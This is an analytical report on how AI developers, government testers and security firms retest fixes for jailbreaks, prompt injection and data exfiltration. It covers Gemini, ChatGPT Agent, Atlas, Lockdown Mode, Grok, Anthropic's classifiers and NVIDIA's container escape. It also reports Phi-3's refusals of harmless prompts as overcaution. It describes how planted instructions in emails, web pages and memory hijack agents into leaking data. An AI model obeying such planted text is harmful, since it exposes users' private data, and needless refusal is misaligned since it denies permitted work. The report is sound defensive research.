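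Fixes outside the model can reduce an agent's usefulness more. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had worked on an undefended agent and replayed them against three systems that restrict what an agent may do, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. The researchers did not revise the attacks for each defence, so the true risk could be higher. An owner might accept the drop in task success for an assistant that handles payments, but if the assistant only sorts newsletters, the fix could do more harm than the attack.

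Testers can miss damage to abilities that nobody thought to measure. Anthropic rejected any training method that harmed a set of abilities chosen in advance, but acknowledges that the methods it accepted may have damaged other abilities. Damage from patches to ordinary software can be just as hard to notice. For example, some of the patches that changed unrelated behaviour in 1Password's study rejected valid input.

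### Choosing tests for a fix

Rerunning the old attack can show that a fix stopped it. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a strict version of this test, in which the exploit has to work on the original program, fail after the patch and work again when the tester removes the patch. All 23 of its AI-written patches passed, although only 11 were for an independent project. Removing the patch rules out an unrelated cause for the failure, such as a change on the server. With a language model, the tester would need many trials on each version. The defensive patch for PHP would still pass this test easily, and so would a model that had memorised the scammer's wording.

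Held-out attacks, kept out of the training set, can reveal that kind of memorising if they differ enough from the training attacks. For the email assistant, the developer would do better to hold back whole techniques than a random sample of messages, because a random sample of 7,132 rewordings would consist mostly of rewordings of attacks already in the training set. The developer also has to avoid using the held-out attacks to choose between fixes, because several rounds of keeping whichever version scores best would in effect fit the fix to those attacks.

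Maintainers' tests check whether a patched program still does what its developers intended in the cases they thought of. When a patch fails them, someone has to find out whether it left the flaw open, broke something or merely took a different approach. The developer of the email assistant could write a rough equivalent using ordinary requests with known correct results, and run it with and without a scammer's message in the inbox.

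Fresh attacks can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in the other tests. If they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on the attacker's skill. For open-source software, the attacker should be able to read the patch, since real attackers can. If the developer trains on a successful attack, the next retest will need new ones.

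## Test-and-fix cycles observed at AI developers and government testers

Companies that sell AI systems find and fix vulnerabilities in their own products, sometimes with help from government testers, and several have published accounts of this work. To judge such an account, a reader needs to know who attacked the system, what the developer changed, who attacked it again, which attacks they used, and how often those attacks worked. Few of the accounts include all of this information.

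### Microsoft's Phi-3 models

Phi-3 is a family of small language models from 2024, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the five-stage cycle that Microsoft repeated to train them to avoid harmful output. The developers assembled training examples, trained the models on them, and ran benchmarks to choose the most promising versions. A red team then attacked those versions, and the developers used the results to decide what the next round of training should target.

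The red team worked independently of the developers, and its categories of harm did not always match those in the training data. It imitated ordinary users who simply ask for something harmful and more determined users who try common encodings and known jailbreaks, but not experts who spend weeks on one model. Software scored most of the answers, and the team checked the scores by hand.

After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content on a set of prompts that the red team had used. But some of the training data targeted risks that the red team had reported, so the test prompts may have closely resembled what the models had been trained to refuse. The red team attacked new versions of the models in each round, which could have shown whether the improvement was more general, but Microsoft published no success rates for individual rounds.

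The finished models also refused many harmless requests. On a public test with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, the smallest Phi-3 model refused 75.0% of the unsafe prompts and 23.2% of the safe ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B did better on both, refusing 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and 2.4% of the safe ones. Microsoft did not publish Phi-3's results on this test from before the safety training, so we can't tell how much of this overcaution came from the fixes.

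### Google's retraining of Gemini

Google DeepMind tested a fix with both old and new attacks and got very different results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation much like the email assistant's. A user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains a hidden instruction to send the attacker something private from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The researchers used attack programs to refine the instruction over many queries, then tested it on conversations they had not used to refine it. Developing a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

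To make Gemini 2.5 more resistant to hidden instructions, the team collected thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses in which the model ignored the hidden instruction and finished the user's task. They trained the model on these pairs and added reinforcement learning. They included the email tool in the training data but left out the calendar tool, so that they could use the calendar tests to check whether the resistance extended to a tool the model hadn't been trained on.

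The same team carried out the retest, starting with 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, all involving tools that the training had left out. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then ran its attack programs directly against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of unseen conversations in which each program's best attack stole the passport number.

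| Attack program | Task | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with the old attacks. They report an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points across the six rows. Much of it comes from Beam Search, which adds random-looking text to its attacks. The success rates of the two programs that write ordinary sentences fell by about 29 points on average. TAP's success rate fell far less on the calendar task than on the email task, but Actor-Critic's fell more, so it remains unclear how well the training carried over to a new tool.

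Comparing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0 also doesn't isolate the effect of the security training, because the models differed in other ways. Gemini 2.5 was more capable, which the researchers think probably made it easier to attack with ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Isolating the effect would require comparing Gemini 2.5 with a version of the same model that hadn't received the security training.

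A much simpler fix did better on the hardest task. The researchers added a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal the user's private information. TAP's success rate on the calendar task was then 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the retrained Gemini 2.5. But the warning could interfere when a user wants the assistant to send private details to someone they trust. The researchers ran all these tests on the model alone, without the other protections in Google's products.

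### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs programs for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two vulnerabilities of a kind also found in conventional software. Under certain circumstances, they could let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

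CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities unexploitable. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers. CAISI then got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A team that tested only the software, or only the model, could easily have missed this attack.

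OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. It does not describe the change or say whether CAISI ran the chain again. A rerun would have taken few attempts, since the attack used to work half the time. But a chain fails if any one of its steps fails, so repairing the software would stop this attack even if the agent were as easy to hijack as before. A hijacked agent could still misuse whatever access its user had given it. One day is plausible for a software patch but short for retraining and testing a model, so the agent probably still tended to follow planted instructions.

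### Repeated rounds with the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute's work with OpenAI came closer to a full cycle. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response to each set of findings, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week.

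The testers had much more help than a real attacker would. OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, internal policies, and the written reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others led it to change the product configuration that had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

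OpenAI tested its improved monitors against a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks, but its September account gives no success rate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), from the product's launch in July, reports that the institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI says it patched all seven and would share the updated system with the institute for further testing, so at launch the public had only OpenAI's word that the latest patches worked.

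The system card also reports that the monitoring model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a difficult test set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Because the set also contained borderline cases, this figure doesn't show how many of those jailbreaks still got through.

OpenAI also hired other attackers. Sixteen people with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI says that before launch it either fixed each of these 16 or decided on review that the content was allowed. The number of open vulnerabilities can therefore fall because a developer decides that some content is allowed, as well as because it fixes something. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the product and found three ways past some of the safeguards but none past all of them.

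By the end of the summer, according to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Developing a universal attack now required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably lose the account before finishing. This is useful evidence of how hard an attack is, which a success rate alone doesn't measure, but it also means that universal attacks were still possible. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings.

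In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against misuse for hacking. In six hours, it developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI says in the model's April system card that it then updated the safeguards several times, but that the institute couldn't verify the final ones because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from OpenAI's other external testing campaigns, but those results don't show whether the institute's jailbreak still worked.

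In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI commits to reproducing, mitigating and retesting the jailbreaks people report. It also spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The security vendor Penligent points out that, according to the card, the UK institute found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

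For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and searched for new ones with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI reports in a separate post that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in the model itself, before counting the filters around it. But a single figure for the whole set doesn't show how much of the improvement is on jailbreaks OpenAI had not seen before.

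### Anthropic's classifiers and bounties

Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to block questions and answers about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. It trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Anthropic reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

The company also paid outsiders to attack the filters. In the first bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. In February 2025, the company held a public challenge with HackerOne, which runs bug bounties. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed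 all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Even the universal jailbreak would hardly have changed the average success rate over so many chats.

CAISI and the UK institute tested several versions of the classifiers, some before release and some after. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of weakness they found and how the company responded. Falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content could get it past the filters, and Anthropic patched this weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised a harmful conversation so that the usual detection methods missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, not only that exploit.

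To retest the patch, a tester would want to try other false claims of authority, while retesting the restructuring would need new kinds of disguise, because that fix was supposed to cover those too. Anthropic reports neither test and gives no success rates before or after any of its changes. It also says that its improved filters can recognise disguised content however an attacker encodes it, which testing a finite set of encodings could not establish.

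The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, and they had versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. So they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and adapt it as they added safeguards. They also built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve the safeguards when it published its account.

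*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, January 2026) presented a new generation of classifiers that read each of the model's answers together with the conversation that led to it. The old classifiers judged answers in isolation, which left them open to some attacks. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack on the new classifiers got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Some harmful answers may still have got through, because an attack that produced seven full answers, or eight vaguer ones, would not have counted as a success. The new classifiers refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so their protection did not depend on blocking many legitimate requests.

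Anthropic now runs a continuing bounty for universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems, which gives outsiders a reason to try again after each change. Readers would need to know how many people tried, and for how long, to judge what a period without successful attacks means.

### From the Atlas loop to GPT-Red

OpenAI has automated much of the cycle for prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process that found the resignation-letter attack. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the browser's agent. Before committing to an attack, it sends a draft to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacker uses these to revise the draft, and can repeat this several times.

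When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, focusing on attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the traces to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards. By December 2025, the company had sent a retrained agent to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also feed techniques from real attacks into the same process.

OpenAI hoped its attacker program would find attacks before outsiders did, partly because the program could read the agent's private reasoning. It also said the program had found strategies its human red team had not. But OpenAI did not publish the number of successful attacks, the success rate against the old agent or the new one, or the results of any retest, so readers can't tell whether the update stopped most of the new attacks or only a few.

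Five months earlier, OpenAI had published ChatGPT Agent's success rates at resisting attacks, but not the attacks themselves. In scenarios based on red teaming, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time, compared with 89% for Operator running on o3, an older agent. But it resisted only 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, compared with 80% for Operator, and 67% of attempts to make it fetch data and then leak it, compared with 75%. With comparable figures for Atlas, readers could have checked whether it also did worse than an older agent on some tests.

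At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues trained a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. Each side learned from the other's successes, so GPT-Red had to find new methods as the defenders improved. Earlier versions helped train several of OpenAI's models, and GPT-Red itself generated attacks used to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for human attackers.

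Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and tasks that its training had not covered directly. They trained it on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each kind of task and left out agentic programming altogether. The model resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Scoring errors may have lowered these figures somewhat, but the model clearly still had weaknesses.

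Other results were better. Resistance to one class of attack, in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. After the researchers corrected one scoring error, none of the competition's original human attacks still worked. OpenAI's announcement, also cited here as the work of Wallace and colleagues, gives a failure rate of only 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. That figure doesn't apply to the email assistant, whose attacker plants instructions in other people's mail.

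GPT-Red generated the attacks used in training and in most of these retests, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular. The human attacks avoid this problem, but they are old and static. OpenAI's rate of under 4% is also an average over attempts, not the share of scenarios that a persistent attacker could break. In the separate test that Schneier quoted, repeated attempts considerably raised the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol.

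The older tests had become too easy to measure further progress. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of known attacks through connected apps, GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8%, and both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100%. On a harder set of attacks through search and other tools, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0%, up from 69.7% for GPT-5.4. A developer using only the easier test would have missed both this improvement and the 9% of harder attacks that still worked.

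GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published its account in July. The case is good evidence that the attacks transferred from a simulation to a working system, but it doesn't yet show whether the safeguards work.

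### Limits of developers' own accounts

These cycles involve widely used products, and some of the testers had access that academic researchers rarely get, so the accounts are particularly useful for learning what kinds of vulnerabilities exist and where. They are less useful for estimating how often fixes work, because the developers decided which cases to describe and which numbers to release, and a company has little reason to publicise a fix that failed.

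Companies sometimes publish unfavourable results, such as Google's 94.6% and OpenAI's admission that the UK institute could not check the company's final safeguards. But no outside tester in these accounts published its own success rates from before and after a fix. To do that, testers would need permission to publish their counts and access to both versions of the system.

The accounts also lack a comparison group. When a developer releases a new model, its general abilities, training data and the filters around it may all change together, so some attacks would probably have stopped working even without a fix aimed at them. OpenAI warns that its policies, test sets and scorers change too, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. To measure what a fix contributed, the developer could train two copies of the same model, only one with the fix, and have the same attackers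 spend the same effort on each.

In a similar but smaller-scale experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller GPT-5 models against different attackers and tested them on attacks held out from training. Models trained against an attacker that was also learning became robust faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker. This supports the method but doesn't measure how much GPT-Red contributed to GPT-5.6.

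Government testers can provide some independent scrutiny, but only when companies give them access to their models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its 2026 release, although it was due to get the model later. Testing after release can still find vulnerabilities, but users may already be exposed to them by then.

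## Cases in which a fix was incomplete or was never checked

Anyone who can use a product can attack it again after the vendor announces a fix and publish the result, even if the vendor doesn't publish its own. In five cases from 2024 to 2026, involving NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, outside researchers found that an attack still worked or that a safeguard had a gap. People seldom write about a fix that held, so these cases are useful for learning how fixes fail but not for estimating how often they do.

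Reports use "bypass" for quite different situations. An NVIDIA patch failed to remove the flaw it was meant to fix. Researchers twice found a new way around a safeguard in ChatGPT. One way to leak data from xAI's chatbot, Grok, still worked 11 weeks after xAI learned of it, and another still worked after xAI had closed the ticket.

### NVIDIA's container software

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets programs inside containers use graphics processors. A container packages a program with its files and should keep it apart from the rest of the machine, which matters when a cloud company runs several customers' AI models on the same hardware. In September 2024, the security company Wiz found that a malicious container could escape and take full control of the host machine. NVIDIA released a patched version, 1.16.2, on September 26, and Wiz urged users to install it.

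NVIDIA's toolkit checked certain files before using them, and an attacker could exploit a race condition by changing the files in between. Yupeng (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-23359* that NVIDIA's patch restricted one form of the attack but left another working. Every version up to 1.17.3 remained vulnerable.

Several teams noticed the gap. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that the company's researchers found it while reviewing the patch, which they were analysing by October 2024. Yupeng credits a colleague, Lei Wang, and Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team. These accounts don't establish who was first, but if several teams could find the gap in open-source code, attackers could have too. Wiz withheld the technical details of the original flaw until NVIDIA had a better patch. That patch, version 1.17.4, was available by February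 14, 2025, about four and a half months after the first one.

NVIDIA treated the gap as a new vulnerability with its own number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. This can mislead a customer who tracks only the original number. Slides for *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a talk from Wiz (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025), still list 1.16.2 as the version that fixed the original flaw. Anyone who relied on the slides and installed that version would still have an exploitable toolkit. In its written account, Wiz tells everyone to install 1.17.4.

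Trend Micro reports that the flaw is still exploitable even in version 1.17.4 if an administrator turns on an optional feature, so two companies running that version can get different results from the same retest. In a statement that Wiz published, NVIDIA thanked Wiz for finding the vulnerability and working with its security team, but did not explain why the first patch was incomplete or how NVIDIA had tested it.

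### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

The attack in *ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, closely resembles the one on the email assistant. Radware found that when ChatGPT could read a Gmail inbox and browse the web, a hidden instruction in an email could make it send private details to an outsider. The user only had to ask for a summary of the inbox. Radware reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI told the company on September 3 that it had fixed it.

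The attack added stolen data to a web address that the agent then opened. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI strengthened its guardrails and stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses, even if explicitly told to.

Radware then found a way, which it called ZombieAgent, to get data out without altering an address. It reported this to OpenAI in September 2025, the same month OpenAI told Radware about the first fix. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT connectors to steal data* reports that OpenAI released another fix on December 16.

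Whether the first fix failed depends on what OpenAI meant it to do. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it failed to stop ChatGPT from altering addresses, but a stranger's email could still make ChatGPT leak the contents of an inbox. Users care about the leak, so a retest should check whether private data gets out by any route. The developer of the email assistant could put a made-up password in a test inbox and search every outgoing request for the password or altered forms of it.

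OpenAI's response to ZombieAgent was broader, limiting where the agent can go as well as how it can alter an address. It restricted the agent from opening links that came from emails, except for some well-known public ones, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent on January 8, three weeks after the new fix, but the announcement does not report a retest.

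The announcement also describes a more persistent version of the attack, in which the planted instruction stores malicious rules in the agent's long-term memory. The agent then follows these rules every time someone uses it, without another malicious email. Blocking new malicious emails would not remove rules already stored, so a tester who always starts with a fresh account could approve a fix that leaves earlier victims exposed.

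Customers had little chance of checking for themselves whether the fix worked. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the leak left no trace in the customer's own logs or network traffic. Customers had to trust OpenAI or wait for someone like Radware to test the agent again.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for customers who need more protection from prompt injection. It limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web or to other services, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It was first available on enterprise plans, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the company warned that data could still leak, for example through "unforeseen combinations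 of capabilities".

The security company Check Point found a similar leak in ChatGPT, which can preview a web page inside a conversation and isolates the preview to limit the page's contact with the outside world. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open pop-up windows, but the underlying permissions still allowed them. Check Point got around the interception and opened a window whose content was not subject to Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

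In an older desktop version of ChatGPT, the attack worked without a click. A malicious custom chatbot could send the whole conversation to an attacker while the user chatted with it, as Duggan (2026) explains in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*. Check Point's report does not describe any real attacks that used the flaw.

OpenAI told Check Point on September 18 that it had removed the pop-up permissions from the preview. Check Point retried the technique, found that it no longer worked, and published its findings on November 5. Neither Duggan nor The Hacker News gives the date of Check Point's original report, so it is unclear how long the repair took.

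This is the only one of the five cases in which the accounts say that the people who found the vulnerability retested the final fix. The fix also looks sound, because OpenAI removed the permission the attack depended on instead of trying to block one more way of using it. Check Point's retest is good evidence that its own technique no longer works, but it doesn't rule out other ways of escaping from the preview.

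A week before Check Point's disclosure, the security firm Parameter Labs described a flaw in the same preview that let an attacker take over a user's account through a shared conversation. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two vulnerabilities are different, so the account takeover is not evidence that OpenAI's fix for the pop-ups failed.

Check Point also reported two other ChatGPT vulnerabilities in 2026. One let a malicious prompt secretly leak a conversation, and OpenAI fixed it on February 20, according to The Hacker News (2026). The other, which appears in Check Point Research's *AI Research* listing for September 8, leaked data between accounts. ChatGPT had several vulnerabilities with similar consequences, each needing its own fix and retest, although the headlines alone could suggest that OpenAI had failed to fix one vulnerability four times.

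Check Point advises organisations to treat the applications, connectors and other components around a model as targets too, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Testers of a setting like Lockdown Mode should therefore try every feature that can display or send content. Testing only the features that the setting turns off would have missed the preview.

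### Two data leaks in Grok

The security company Adversa AI found that when a user asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page, Grok could be made to send the attacker the user's name, rough location and subscription tier, along with everything the user had typed in the conversation. The page's instructions were encrypted, so filters that scan text could not read them. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) withholds the working attack and doesn't give a success rate.

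Adversa AI told xAI about the attack on June 3, 2026, both directly and through the company's bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix, and did not answer further messages on August 4 and 10. Adversa AI could still reproduce the attack on August 19, and published its account the next day. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that the attack still worked at that point. xAI may have fixed it since.

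The 77 days between the report and the last successful attack are not unusual. OpenAI also took 77 days to tell Radware that it had fixed ShadowLeak. But OpenAI announced a fix that others could test, whereas xAI did not say whether it had changed anything. The xAI case is therefore one of a flaw left open, and we can't use it to judge how well xAI's fixes work.

xAI could stop the original attack by blocking pages that contain encrypted instructions, but the underlying vulnerability would remain. Adversa AI recommends treating such text as a reason for review and never relying on it to block attacks. It prefers that the software around the model require confirmation before the agent contacts a new address.

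In 2024, the security blog Embrace The Red described a way to make Grok leak a user's chat messages and IP address. xAI closed the ticket, claiming that the vulnerability had no practical impact, and the attack continued to work. According to the blog's post *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, three volunteers reproduced it on their first try. In a post of the same name, Willison quotes the researcher as writing that xAI closed all the reports as "Informational".

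After the first report, xAI added each user's name, handle and region to Grok's system prompt. From then on, the attack could always leak at least those details, even if the user had typed nothing sensitive. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, such as making answers more relevant, but it is the kind of change for which the OWASP AI Exchange recommends keeping a record of accepted attacks.

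### How these cases became public

People learned that these fixes were incomplete only by examining the products again. Nobody knows how many other fixes outsiders retested without finding a problem, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often fixes fail. Experiments on software patches do provide failure rates, but those rates apply only to the bugs and tools tested.

The public record also depends on what vendors count as a vulnerability. NVIDIA's incomplete patch has two CVE numbers, while Duggan found none for the Lockdown Mode flaw. A count of failed fixes based on CVE numbers would therefore over-represent software that customers install themselves, compared with services such as ChatGPT. Adversa AI used the same encryption technique to jailbreak Google's Gemini but did not report it to Google, whose vulnerability disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

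Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products or services. Adversa AI, for example, writes that its own platform stops the attack on coding agents. Such companies have an interest in making a flaw sound new and serious, and are less likely to publicise a retest that finds nothing. There is less reason to doubt that the attacks worked, since NVIDIA and OpenAI made further changes in response to the findings.

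### Regressions after an update

None of the five cases involves a model update that brought back a vulnerability the vendor had fixed. The clearest documented regression is still the WebKit flaw, which was in ordinary software. The closest example among AI products is ChatGPT Agent, which was less resistant to data theft than the older Operator, but that comparison uses average rates for two different agents, so it doesn't show that any particular fix stopped working.

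Outsiders would have trouble documenting a regression. They would have to save the exploit, keep testing it long after publication, and find out when the vendor changed the model, which vendors often don't announce. Few researchers have much reason to do this for an attack they have already published, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that regressions are rare.

The success rate of Adversa AI's jailbreak of Gemini fell sharply between June and August 2026, although Adversa AI had not reported the jailbreak to Google. Adversa AI could not tell whether Google had updated its filters, its model or both. If the drop was a side effect of some other change, Google may have no test that would detect the jailbreak if a later update made it work again.

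### Common errors in declaring a fix effective

In the published accounts of these cases, no vendor explains how it tested its fix before announcing it. The cases can therefore show that a fix had a gap a better retest could have found, but not which mistake the vendor made. The table gives the closest case for each common error.

| Error | Closest case | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
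| Retesting only the original input | NVIDIA's first patch left another form of the attack working | Try other ways to reach the same unsafe step |
| Testing once | No public case found, but ShadowLeak shows the risk | Repeat the attack on the old and new versions |
| Closing one route | After OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses, data could still leak | Look for the harm itself, by whatever route |
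| Testing a version other than the deployed one | No public case found; NVIDIA's 1.17.4 is exposed only with an optional feature on | Test the version and settings that are in use |
| Accepting the vendor's statement as proof | Users installed NVIDIA's 1.16.2 as the fixed version | Have someone outside the vendor retest |
| Not retesting after later changes | xAI added personal details to Grok's system prompt while a leak was open | Rerun old attacks after every change, including those whose risk the vendor accepted |

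The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023 distinguished between patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability, and NVIDIA's first patch illustrates the difference. If NVIDIA had rerun only Wiz's original exploit, the patch would probably have passed. Trend Micro's researchers found the gap by studying the patch, which suggests that retesters should have the changed code as well as the old exploit.

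A single retest can make an ineffective fix look successful, as ShadowLeak shows. In Radware's repeated runs, a simple version of the attack worked about half the time, so it would have had about an even chance of failing in one retest even if OpenAI's fix had done nothing. Better wording raised the success rate considerably, so a retest should also use the strongest version of the attack. One attempt may not be enough for ordinary software either. The attack that got past NVIDIA's first patch depended partly on timing, so a single attempt could have failed by chance.

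Testers are most likely to test the wrong version while a vendor is still changing the product. The UK AI Security Institute received a version of GPT-5.5 with a configuration problem. If nobody had noticed, the institute might have approved or rejected safeguards that no user had. An administrator who tests NVIDIA's 1.17.4 with its default settings and later turns on the optional feature would make a similar mistake.

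On its ShadowLeak page, dated September 18, 2025, Radware wrote that OpenAI had confirmed and fixed the vulnerability. That was reasonable for the attack Radware had reported, but Radware reported a new attack route to OpenAI that same month. A customer who read only the September page could have reconnected ChatGPT to company email nearly three months before OpenAI closed the new route.

Trend Micro advises organisations to check every security patch as soon as they apply it. Customers can do this for NVIDIA's toolkit, which they run on their own machines, if they have a working exploit or can hire someone who does. Customers of ChatGPT or Grok usually have neither the exploit nor access to the servers' logs, so the outsiders best placed to check a fix are often the people who reported the vulnerability. A vendor can help by telling them when the fix is live and what it changed, as OpenAI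 did with Check Point. They can then publish what they tried and how many times it failed.
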